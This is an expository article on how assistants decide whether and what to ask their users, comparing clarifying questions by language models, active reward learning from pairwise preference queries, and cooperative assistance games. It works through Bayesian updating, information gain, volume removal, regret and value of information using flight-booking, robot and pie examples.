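# Clarifying questions by language models, active reward learning and assistance games

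## What do clarifying questions, preference queries and assistance games have in common?

Clarifying questions, active reward learning and assistance games all address the same problem, in which a machine has to help a person but only the person knows what the help should achieve. Clarifying questions come from research on dialogue, and today the machine that asks them is usually a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. Active reward learning and assistance games developed largely in robotics, and both have a mathematical theory of asking. The machine is the *assistant* and the person is the *user*, although papers on assistance games usually call them "robot" and "human". What the user wants is the *objective*, or intent, written θ.

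### Tennis articles, dinner plates and a pie

A clarifying question is a question in ordinary language about an ambiguous or incomplete request. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy reading tennis articles. The user may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their serve, and an assistant that recommends articles can ask which. In the paper's experiments, the language model GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions, open questions about hobbies, or descriptions of invented articles for the user to accept or reject, depending on the version. It then read the transcript and predicted which real articles the user would want to read.

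A preference query is more rigid, because an algorithm picks a small set of options and the user names the best one. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates from the kitchen table and has to find out how fast its owner wants it to move. The robot shows two motions, one at 4.9 metres per second and one at 5.1, and the owner chooses between them. Each choice is evidence about a *reward function*, a rule that scores every outcome by how good it is for the user. Bıyık and colleagues assume the reward function is a weighted sum of features of the motion, so the robot only has to learn the weights. Learning a reward function this way is called active reward learning when the learner selects its own queries.

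In an assistance game, asking a question is one of the actions the assistant can take. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave an example on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her while she is at the office. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot's best plan is to make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie.

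*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave assistance games their standard form, in which the user and assistant share one reward function that only the user knows. People often use the paper's title, or its abbreviation CIRL, as another name for assistance games, though Hadfield-Menell described CIRL on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the simplest case of a wider class. The assistant gets no separate reward for asking questions; Alice's robot, for example, asks because the answer leads to a better pie.

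The pie example also shows how active reward learning is narrower than an assistance game. A reward learner asks first and acts afterwards, so it cannot make the crust, ask its question, and then finish the pie. According to Shah, an assistance game with a communication phase followed by an action phase is equivalent to reward learning.

Clarifying questions follow the same pattern. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary conversation between a user and a language model as an assistance game in which the moves are requests, questions, answers, corrections and actions. The underlying idea is older than language models. According to the literature review in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), Paek and Horvitz proposed in 2000 that a dialogue system should assign probabilities to the user's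 possible intentions and choose between asking and acting by comparing their expected utilities.

### A flight to Boston

A small example has all the parts that these approaches share. A user says, "Book me a flight to Boston on Friday." The user wants either the cheapest flight or the earliest one. A third flight is a compromise, fairly cheap and fairly early. The numbers in the table are rewards.

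| Flight booked | User wants the cheapest (probability 0.6) | User wants the earliest (probability 0.4) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Early flight | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Compromise flight | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The possible objectives are the cheapest flight and the earliest flight. The assistant's *belief* is a probability distribution over these objectives, here 0.6 and 0.4. If the assistant has to book at once, its best choice is the compromise flight, even though that flight isn't the best under either objective. Its average value is 7, compared with 6 for booking the best flight for the most likely objective.

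The assistant could also ask, "Do you want the cheapest flight or the earliest?" To decide whether to ask, it needs a *user model*, which gives the probability of each answer for each objective the user might have. It also needs a penalty for asking and an action that depends on the answer. If only one flight to Boston had a seat left, the question would be pointless because the answer couldn't change the booking. The examples of the tennis articles, the plates and the pie have the same parts, with one missing.

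| | Clarifying question (tennis articles) | Preference query (plates) | Assistance game (pie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the reader wants from tennis articles | Weights on features of the motion | The filling Alice wants |
| Belief | Usually not written down | A distribution over weights | A distribution over fillings |
| User model | Usually left to the language model | A formula for the probability of each choice | A policy: how Alice acts and answers, given her objective |
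| Possible questions | Any sentence | Any set of motions to choose from | Any action that brings information |
| Cost of asking | The user's time and effort | A price for each query | A deduction from the shared reward |
| Later action | Recommend articles | Move as the learned weights require | Add the filling |

In practice, researchers account for the burden of answering questions in different ways. Bıyık and colleagues base the penalty for a query on how long the answer takes and how many similar queries the user has already seen. In one of their experiments, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize messages that exceed a word budget, with the penalty rising from 0 to 1 as the message grows to twice the budget. Li and colleagues gave every user five minutes and compared how well different ways of asking used that time.

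### What an answer does to a belief

When an answer arrives, the assistant revises its belief with Bayes' rule. Write b(θ) for the probability of an objective before the answer, the *prior*, and b′(θ) for its probability afterwards, the *posterior*. For a question q and an answer a,

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{P(a \mid q, \theta)\; b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid q, \theta')\; b(\theta')}$$

The updated probability of each objective is its prior probability times the probability that a user with that objective would give this answer, rescaled so that the updated probabilities add up to 1. The second factor, P(a | q, θ), is the user model.

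Suppose users answer the flight question in line with their objective nine times out of ten, and otherwise misread it or reply in haste. If a user answers "cheapest", the cheapest flight gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the earliest gets 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.93 and 0.07. The cheapest flight is now worth 9.3 on average, more than the compromise. If users answered at random, the rule would multiply both prior probabilities by 0.5, and rescaling would return them to 0.6 and 0.4.

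Suppose a robot asks a person to choose between moving at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. If every speed from 0 to 10 is equally likely beforehand to be the one the person prefers, the query splits the range exactly in half, and a reliable answer would rule out half of the possible speeds. But a person cannot tell the two motions apart, so the answer is close to random. Bıyık and colleagues use this example to argue that a robot should consider the user's ability to answer when choosing its queries.

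A user model also covers the request itself, since the request is something the user did and Bayes' rule applies to it as well as to replies. If people in a hurry nearly always mention the time of day, then a request that doesn't mention it is already evidence that the user wants the cheapest flight. In assistance games, what the assistant infers from a single action depends on the user's entire policy, so the same words from users with different habits should lead to different beliefs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence as distinctive of these games.

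*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,\log_2 b(\theta)$$

This is the average surprise, in bits, at finding out the true objective. It is 0 when one objective is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. The belief of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the assistant is nearly as uncertain as it would be about a coin toss. After the answer "cheapest", the entropy falls to 0.36 bits. A single answer can also raise entropy. If users answered correctly only six times in ten, the answer "earliest" would make the two objectives equally likely and raise the entropy to 1 bit. But averaged over all possible answers, entropy never rises. In 1956 Lindley proposed rating an experiment by this average reduction in entropy, the *expected information gain*. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026)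 describes it as a widely used criterion in the design of experiments.

Entropy doesn't depend on rewards. If the compromise flight had a reward of 10 instead of 7 for both kinds of user, the uncertainty about the user would be the same, but no answer could improve the booking. The *value of information* instead measures how much an answer is expected to increase the reward of the next action.

### Hypotheses on paper and hypotheses in a network

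All this arithmetic requires a *hypothesis space*, the set of objectives that the assistant treats as possible. The space is *explicit* if its designers have listed the objectives or described them by parameters. In the flight example, the list has two objectives. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a continuous space with infinitely many hypotheses.

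Explicit spaces can be too large to list. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, without showing the assistant the plan. The game has about 10^400 possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The space is still explicit because each hypothesis has a definite form and a definite reward. Every goal is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each with one of ten types of block (air counts as one), and a program can work out how many blocks the players still have to place or break to match it. The assistant's belief about the goal is not explicit, because the assistant relies on a neural network that predicts rewards and the player's next actions instead of storing a probability for each goal.

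Nobody has written down everything a person might mean by "book me a flight to Boston on Friday". The user may collect points with one airline, refuse to change planes, or need to land before a funeral. A language model can respond sensibly to any of these if the user mentions it, so in some sense its hypothesis space contains them. But this hypothesis space is *implicit*, meaning that it exists only in the model's behaviour.

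A language model's implicit range of possible preferences has an advantage over an explicit list because it doesn't completely rule out preferences that nobody listed. If an assistant's list contains only "cheapest" and "earliest", the wish for a direct flight has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no answer can raise that probability, and the assistant will interpret every reply as a preference for the cheapest or the earliest flight.

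The model lacks a number to put into the formulas. One could have it handle the Boston request a hundred times and count the bookings, ask it for a probability, or compute how probable it finds the sentence "the user wants the cheapest flight", but the results might not agree. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues caution that probabilities computed from the text itself often shift with typos and length, which have nothing to do with what the user wants. Still, there is some evidence that talk of beliefs in language models is more than a figure of speech. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, this worked well enough that they consider the description useful. But a stable degree of belief could still change in the wrong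 way when the user answers a question, so the result does not settle whether such a model learns from its user as Bayes' rule requires.

Some systems explicitly list part of the hypothesis space. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a few possible intents in plain sentences, five in one of their experiments, and score how well each fits the conversation. They use these weighted hypotheses, called a *particle belief*, because nobody can enumerate all the intents that language can express. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the list is part of the training environment. Each ambiguous query comes with its possible interpretations, a simulated user receives one of them, and the assistant has to find out by asking which answer that user needs. The experimenters therefore have an explicit hypothesis space, although the assistant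 they train may not have one.

The guarantees in this field apply to assistants whose possible objectives, and often whose beliefs about them, are written down explicitly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game always has an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the state of the world and the assistant's belief about θ. Bıyık and colleagues proved a condition for when a robot that maximises information gain should stop asking questions, and that condition includes the entropy of a distribution over weights. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms with which a user and an assistant learn near-optimal strategies over many rounds, again with a set of possible θ fixed in advance. Training a language model does not specify such a set. It selects a network for its outputs, and many different internal computations can produce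 the same outputs, but only some of those computations keep track of what the user might want. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and he thought the inference methods available in 2021 could not handle the uncertainty that a very advanced system would have to track. It is unclear what the theorems imply for a model whose possible objectives and beliefs are not written down.

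## How does active reward learning choose its questions?

In active reward learning, the robot shows the user two motions, the user picks one, and the robot updates its belief about the reward function. It then uses the new belief to choose the next pair. Sadigh and colleagues built such a loop for a simulated car, and *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) gives the method in full. Later work mostly kept the loop and changed the rule for choosing the pair.

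### One turn of the loop

The designers first choose some *features*, which are measurable properties of a motion. Sadigh's car had five: keeping away from the edge of the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading along the road, and avoiding the other car. If Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for a motion, or *trajectory*, ξ, the reward is a weighted sum:

$$R_\theta(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)$$

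The objective θ is therefore a list of weights (robotics papers usually write it w or ω). Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory the user prefers, so Sadigh limits the length of the weight vector to 1. The robot starts by treating all such vectors as equally likely.

A query q consists of two trajectories, A and B, that start from the same situation. In the driving task, the other car also behaves identically in both. The standard user model is *noisily rational*, meaning that the user tends to pick the trajectory with the higher reward but makes more mistakes when the two are close:

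$$P(A \mid q, \theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(A)}}{e^{R_\theta(A)} + e^{R_\theta(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot (\Phi(A) - \Phi(B))}}$$

The user picks A half the time when the rewards are equal, 73% of the time when A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time when it is higher by 3. Some papers multiply the rewards by a *rationality coefficient* β, which is large for a user who rarely makes mistakes.

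After the answer, the robot multiplies its belief by this formula, following Bayes' rule. For each comparison, a plane divides the space of weights into those that favour A and those that favour B. The answer lowers the probability of one side without ruling it out. The resulting belief has no simple formula, so the robot approximates it with a sample of weight vectors. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) used 1,000 of them.

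The loop can start from a prior based on demonstrations. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) formed the prior by having the user demonstrate the task before answering queries. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 queries taught the robot as much as 30 queries alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task for a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. With the arm, which is hard to steer, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because poor demonstrations concentrated the prior on the wrong reward functions.

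The robot must still choose its next query. Ideally it would plan a whole tree of questions, each depending on the answers before it, but finding the best tree is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Robots therefore choose *greedily*, picking the query that looks best for the next step and ignoring the ones after it.

### Removing volume

Sadigh and colleagues chose the query that removes the most *volume* from the hypothesis space. To see what volume means, leave out the rescaling at the end of Bayes' rule. The belief has a total of 1 before the answer. After answer a, each objective keeps only the fraction P(a | q, θ) of its probability, and the total shrinks to P(a | q), the probability that the robot gave to this answer beforehand. The answer has removed the rest, 1 − P(a | q). Averaged over the possible answers, a query removes

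$$V(q) = 1 - \sum_a P(a \mid q)^2, \qquad P(a \mid q) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,P(a \mid q, \theta)$$

With two options, this is largest when the robot considers both answers equally likely, and it then equals 1/2. Sadigh's own formula maximises the volume removed by whichever answer removes less, and she shows that it selects the same queries.

The volume removed is *adaptively submodular*, which means that the volume a given query is expected to remove never increases as answers come in, whatever those answers are. Because of this property, a theorem guarantees that the greedy robot's expected removal after l queries is at least 1 − e^(−l/k) of what the best possible strategy removes with k queries. That is at least 63% with the same number of queries and at least 95% with three times as many. The theorem assumes that the user's errors follow the logistic formula, that the robot updates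 with the same formula, and that the errors from sampling weights and searching for the best query are negligible. Sadigh adds that one cannot make strict claims about convergence without these idealisations, and that even a perfect search may make little progress if the available trajectories don't allow informative comparisons.

Bıyık and colleagues found in 2019 that removed volume is itself a flawed measure of a question's value. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, every user picks each copy with probability 1/2, whatever their objective, so the query removes half the volume. No other pair can remove more, so this useless query is a global optimum. The answer halves the probability of every objective, and rescaling then restores the old belief, as it did for users who answered the flight question at random. After ten such questions, the robot has removed 99.9% of the volume,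 as the theorem allows, but has learned nothing. In 2020 Bıyık and colleagues concluded that the theorem's guarantee is little evidence of learning, since it applies to the belief before rescaling.

Yet volume removal had worked in Sadigh's experiments. She measured progress by *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the true and the learned weights, which starts at 0 on average and reaches 1 when they point the same way. With simulated drivers, her method came closer to the true weights than both a version that didn't choose its queries actively and one that picked from a fixed sample of queries. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this success to the difficulty of the search. The optimiser usually gets stuck at a local optimum, which may be a more informative query than the global one.

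The search was also slow. Bıyık and Sadigh measured between 79 and 189 seconds per query in five simulated tasks, far too long to keep a person waiting. Having the robot prepare ten queries at once cut this to between 4 and 6 seconds. But the ten best queries tend to be nearly identical. Their most successful remedy starts with a larger pool, repeatedly takes the two most similar queries and discards the less informative one. In a test on a simple linear system, batches needed more queries than one-at-a-time selection to reach the same alignment, because the robot couldn't use the first nine answers to choose the tenth query.

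### Information gain and easy questions

The remedy that Bıyık and colleagues proposed in 2019 is to maximise expected information gain, the average fall in the entropy of the belief. With b′ₐ for the belief after answer a,

$$IG(q) = H(b) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H(b'_a)$$

This form asks how uncertain the robot will be about the objective. A second form is easier to compute and to interpret. Writing out both entropies, and using the fact that P(a | q) b′ₐ(θ) and b(θ) P(a | q, θ) are both the joint probability of θ and a, gives

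$$IG(q) = \sum_{\theta, a} b(\theta)\,P(a \mid q, \theta)\,\log_2 \frac{b'_a(\theta)}{b(\theta)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio b′ₐ(θ)/b(θ) equals P(a | q, θ)/P(a | q). Substituting this and splitting the logarithm into two terms gives

$$IG(q) = H(a \mid q) - \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,H(a \mid q, \theta)$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the objective, and it comes entirely from the user's hesitation or error. A good query therefore has an answer that the user knows but the robot can't predict.

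Suppose a household robot has two equally likely hypotheses, that its owner cares only about speed or that its owner cares only about distance from obstacles. The table compares four pairs of motions, with probabilities from the logistic formula.

| Motions A and B | Probability of A if speed matters | Probability of A if distance matters | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | User's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
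|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A slightly faster, B slightly farther from obstacles | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| A much faster, B much farther from obstacles | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| A much faster, same distance | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Volume removal cannot distinguish among the top three pairs, although one yields 0.71 bits and another yields none. It also ranks the last pair, which yields 0.21 bits, below a pair of identical motions. Information gain ranks identical motions last, because their gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

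Easy questions score well here without an added bonus, but ease alone isn't enough. If every possible user would pick A with probability 0.95, the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 0.29 bits, the same as the user's, so the gain is again zero. A comparison of two options can never yield more than one bit, which is one reason learning from comparisons takes many of them.

### Comparing the two rules

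Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules in four simulated environments: a linear system, a car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past an obstacle. Simulated users with 100 randomly drawn weight vectors answered the queries. To save time, the robot chose each query from 500,000 generated beforehand. Information gain reached a higher alignment for the same number of queries in all four environments. It also led to fewer wrong answers, especially to the early queries.

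In a variant of the test, users could also answer "About Equal". Under the user model, two identical trajectories then no longer maximise the volume removed, because the three answers are not equally likely. Users would choose "About Equal" 46% of the time and each trajectory 27%. The option helped volume removal a good deal, but learning was still faster with information gain. So identical pairs are only part of the problem with volume removal, and the rest comes from questions whose options differ but are hard to compare.

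The simulated users obeyed the logistic formula, which favours any method that relies on it, so the study with people is a harder test. Fifteen participants answered questions about the car and the tossing robot, and twelve about a physical Fetch arm. Each saw 30 queries per task in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each query. On a seven-point scale, they rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They more often reported that they couldn't tell the options apart with volume removal, and the difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot.

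At the end, participants compared two trajectories, each optimal for the reward that one of the rules had learned. For both the car and the tossing robot, they significantly preferred the trajectory for the reward learned with information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left out this comparison for the physical arm because computing the optimal trajectories would have taken too long. The groups were small, and participants had ranked the features at the start to help them answer consistently, which real users wouldn't do. But the ratings of ease don't depend on the logistic formula being right, and they agree with the mathematical prediction.

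### Learning what to do instead of what the weights are

Both rules try to reduce uncertainty about the weights, but users care about the resulting behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving task and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over their range, but the errors in the resulting behaviour clustered around a few values because many different weight vectors have nearly the same best path. A robot can therefore ask questions that distinguish between such vectors without improving its driving.

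Wilde and colleagues therefore select queries by *regret*. They work with costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. Let P be the best path for weights θ_P, let Q be the best path for weights θ_Q, and let c(P, θ_Q) be the cost of path P to a user with weights θ_Q. Then

$$r(\theta_P, \theta_Q) = \frac{c(P, \theta_Q)}{c(Q, \theta_Q)}$$

is the factor by which a user with weights θ_Q overpays if the robot wrongly settles on P. If P costs this user 15 and the best path costs 10, the regret is 1.5. The robot adds the regret of the opposite mistake, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two weight vectors under its current belief, and shows the pair of paths with the highest result. Two vectors with the same best path have a regret of exactly 1 in each direction, the lowest possible value, so the robot has little reason to ask about them.

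High regret also means that the two paths differ clearly in how well they suit the user, so the questions should be easy. In tests, all with simulated users, this rule found good behaviour with fewer queries than an entropy-based rule, and its queries were easier to answer. Wilde and colleagues made the test harder by giving the robot the wrong user model. The robot assumed a fixed error rate for every query, while the simulated users erred more often when the paths were similar.

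Regret resembles the value of information in that both ignore uncertainty that wouldn't change the robot's behaviour. The value of information averages the improvement over all objectives, whereas the regret rule targets the single confusion between objectives that would worsen behaviour most, weighted by how likely it is. Both require knowing which tasks the robot will face. Two weight vectors that produce the same path on an empty road may produce different paths in heavy traffic, and a robot that has only considered the empty road wouldn't try to distinguish them. However, Wilde and colleagues found that errors in behaviour predicted performance in new scenarios better than errors in the weights did.

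### Asking for the reason

A user who picks trajectory A usually knows why, and a comparison throws that knowledge away. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a *feature query*: after choosing, the user names the feature most responsible for the preference. The robot needs a user model for this answer too, and theirs has the same exponential form as before:

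$$P(f \mid q, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)|}}$$

Users are likely to name a feature that has a large weight and differs a lot between the two trajectories. The robot multiplies its belief by the probability of the comparison and by the probability of the named feature. It still selects queries by volume removal, but now considers both answers, the comparison and the named feature, as a pair.

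In simulated driving with seven features and 20 different true rewards, the combined queries gave better results than comparisons alone on all four measures, including regret in new environments. The advantage remained when simulated users made errors. In a small pilot study, real users' comparisons were unexpectedly more reliable when feature queries accompanied them, with a fitted rationality coefficient of 5.65 rather than 1.6. With a reward difference of 0.5, these coefficients imply that users would choose the better trajectory 94% of the time with feature queries and 69% without. Basu and colleagues suggest that their algorithm picks trajectories that differ in only a few features, which makes them easier to compare. Users also felt that naming a feature helped them choose.

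In the main study, ten people answered 20 queries of each type and then judged the learned behaviour in ten new environments. They chose the behaviour learned from the combined queries 74% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from having more user input, since users give two answers to each combined query.

Basu and colleagues also let users reply "I don't know" to the feature question. In simulation, for one true reward, allowing this reply raised the probability that the robot assigned to the correct weights after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. But the probability fell to 0.003 when the robot also predicted these replies while choosing its queries. A more accurate user model should not make learning worse, and Basu and colleagues suspect an interaction with volume removal. Later work found that volume removal can favor useless queries, which makes their suspicion more plausible.

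Feature queries are still much more restrictive than ordinary language. The user can only name features from the designers' list, and only if those features mean something to a person. Free-form questions remove that restriction, but they make it much harder to write down a formula for P(a | q, θ).

### Which rules have a proof

Information gain fixes the flaw in volume removal but lacks its guarantee that choosing questions greedily is near-optimal. Bıyık and colleagues stated a theorem in 2019 that information gain had this guarantee too, but wrote in the 2020 article that it does not, because it is submodular but not adaptively submodular. Submodularity means that returns diminish when the robot fixes its list of questions before hearing any answer, and it holds if the answers are independent given the objective. A robot that adapts its questions to the answers needs adaptive submodularity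 for the guarantee, and this fails because an answer can make later questions more valuable.

For example, suppose a robot is 99% sure that its owner has no special wishes. The remaining 1% is spread evenly over about a million combinations of 20 yes-or-no wishes, and the owner answers without error. Asking about one particular wish gains 0.05 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no. Asking whether the owner has any special wishes gains 0.08 bits. But if the owner says yes, asking about a particular wish then gains a full bit.

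This also limits the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues. They subtract a cost c(q), measured in bits, from each query's information gain, and the robot should stop if and only if every query's gain is less than its cost. Their proof adds up the gains of a sequence of queries and shows that the total can't exceed the number of queries times the best single result. That works for a sequence fixed in advance. If every question in the example has a cost of 0.1 bits, the robot should stop at once under this rule. Yet a robot that asks about special wishes in general, and goes through the 20 particular wishes only after a yes, gains 0.28 bits on average at an average cost of 0.12 bits. The rule is a sensible heuristic for an adaptive robot, but it can make the robot stop too early.

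Greedy entropy reduction is the optimal policy for learning linear preferences under certain assumptions about the user's errors. The evidence for regret-based selection comes from simulations. Its optimisation problem is non-convex, so Wilde and colleagues approximate the solution by sampling weights. For batches, Bıyık and Sadigh extended the volume-removal theorem to two of their methods. Their bound for batches of ten requires ten times as many queries, because the proof uses only the best query in each batch.

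All these results take averages over the robot's own belief. They describe what will happen with a real user only if three conditions hold.

Active reward learning needs a fixed hypothesis space that contains the user's true objective. If the objective is a weighted sum of features, the designers must have included every feature that matters, because more queries can't make up for a missing one. Wilde and colleagues mention that users' answers can seem wrong because they consider features outside the model. When Sadigh tested her method on people, it learned very similar weights for most of them, which she attributed to the limits of her features and simulator. For a language model, these requirements are hard even to check, because nobody has written down its hypothesis space.

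The robot also needs an accurate model of the user, including how often the user errs. Moderate mistakes about the error rate need not be serious. When Basu and colleagues simulated users who were more or less reliable than the robot assumed, the results ranged between those for comparisons alone and those for perfect feature answers. But a robot that chooses questions because they are easy to answer relies on the user model twice, to decide which questions are easy and to interpret the answers.

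Finally, answers have to be independent given the objective, because the robot multiplies their probabilities. Suppose two objectives are equally likely and each answer is correct nine times out of ten. One answer raises the probability of the favoured objective to 0.9, and a second, independent answer that agrees raises it to 0.988. If the user repeats the first answer just to seem consistent, the second adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.9. The robot will still raise it to 0.988, and may stop asking while one user in ten wants the other objective.

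## When does an optimal assistant ask instead of act?

The selection rules of active reward learning rank questions against one another. An assistant can also act without asking anything, and to compare acting with asking, it needs to measure both on the same scale. Bıyık and colleagues had to express the penalty for asking a question in bits to decide when a robot should stop asking questions. In an assistance game, the common scale is the user's reward, so the assistant can compare a question directly with an action such as booking a flight or making a pie crust.

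### A game with one secret

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game as

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

S is the set of world states. A^H and A^R are the actions available to the user and the assistant (H for "human", R for "robot"), and T gives the probability of each next state after a pair of actions. Θ is the hypothesis space of possible user objectives, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the one-step reward for a user with objective θ. P₀ is a prior over the starting state and the objective. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

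The game starts with a state and an objective θ drawn at random from P₀. The user and the assistant both know P₀, but only the user sees θ. At every step, both see the state, choose an action, observe the other's action and receive the same reward. The state then changes, while θ stays fixed. A pair of policies is optimal if it maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

In these terms, a question is an assistant action that slightly reduces the reward and changes only the conversation. An answer is a user action whose probability depends on θ. Because the user and the assistant share the reward, the user has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to ask.

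The older method of inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that someone helping a learner doesn't behave that way. Their example is an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The user makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

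A user with θ = 0.52 who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects users to behave like this concludes only that θ is above one half, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the user instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The user gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. So expert behaviour isn't the best way to teach the robot, even when the robot expects it, and an assistant that accounts for this can infer more from its user's actions.

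### Why the belief is enough to remember

Finding optimal policies for several players who each have private information is NEXP-complete in general, and the known algorithms take doubly exponential time. Finding an optimal pair of policies for an assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the user learns once, at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to treat the two players as one, by introducing a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the user a rule that lists an action for every possible objective. The user takes the action listed for the true objective, and the coordinator uses that action to update a belief about θ.

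This coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker who acts over time while part of the state is hidden. Each state pairs a state of the world with an objective, so the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in this POMDP with the same total reward.

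The reduced problem still takes a lot of computation, as they acknowledge, because the coordinator chooses among rules that specify what the user says under each possible objective, instead of among single actions. If the user can say three things, there are 3² = 9 rules for two possible objectives and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, for 20.

The assistant can forget the conversation and keep only its belief about θ without losing any expected reward. Future rewards depend on the state, on θ and on what the players do next, and the belief contains everything the assistant knows about θ. If two histories end in the same state with the same belief, every plan therefore has the same expected reward after either one. For example, an assistant that is 93% sure the user wants the cheapest flight can act the same way whether it became sure through one clear answer or three vague ones.

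An optimal pair of policies is also the best that two players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the user learned θ. Real users don't coordinate with their assistants this way, so most later work fixes the user's policy in advance, as a user model, and looks for the assistant's best response to it. This problem is also a POMDP, but a simpler one, because only the assistant's actions remain to be chosen. The calculations below use this version.

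### The price of a question

Let U(x, θ) be the reward of a final action x for a user with objective θ. An assistant with belief b that acts at once can expect

$$V(b) = \max_x \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(x, \theta)$$

In the flight example, where the user wants the cheapest flight with probability 0.6 and the earliest with probability 0.4, V(b) is 7, from the compromise flight. The value of information of a question q is the expected improvement on this figure:

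$$VoI(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,V(b'_a) - V(b)$$

where b′ₐ is the belief after answer a. If the user answers "Do you want the cheapest flight or the earliest?" truthfully, the assistant books the right flight and earns 10 either way. The question is worth 10 − 7 = 3. The assistant should ask if the trouble to the user costs less than 3, and otherwise book the compromise.

Now suppose users answer correctly 80% of the time. They answer "cheapest" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. That answer raises the probability that they want the cheapest flight to 0.48/0.56 = 0.857, which gives the cheap flight an expected value of 8.57. They answer "earliest" with probability 0.44, which gives the early flight an expected value of 7.27. The average value after asking is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 8, so the question is worth only 1.

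If answers are right 60% of the time, the question is worth nothing, because the assistant would book the compromise whatever the answer. "Cheapest" would make the cheap flight worth 6.9, still less than the compromise, and "earliest" would leave the two objectives equally likely.

One question can provide more information than another and still be less useful. The user is equally likely to prefer an aisle or a window seat, regardless of the fare, but this airline assigns seats without taking requests. A truthful answer to "Aisle or window?" gives one bit of information, compared with 0.97 bits for the fare question, so an assistant that maximised information gain would ask about the seat first.

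| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected reward after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare, answers always right | 0.97 | 10 | 3 |
| Fare, answers right 80% of the time | 0.27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fare, answers right 60% of the time | 0.03 | 7 | 0 |
| Seat, answers always right | 1.00 | 7 | 0 |

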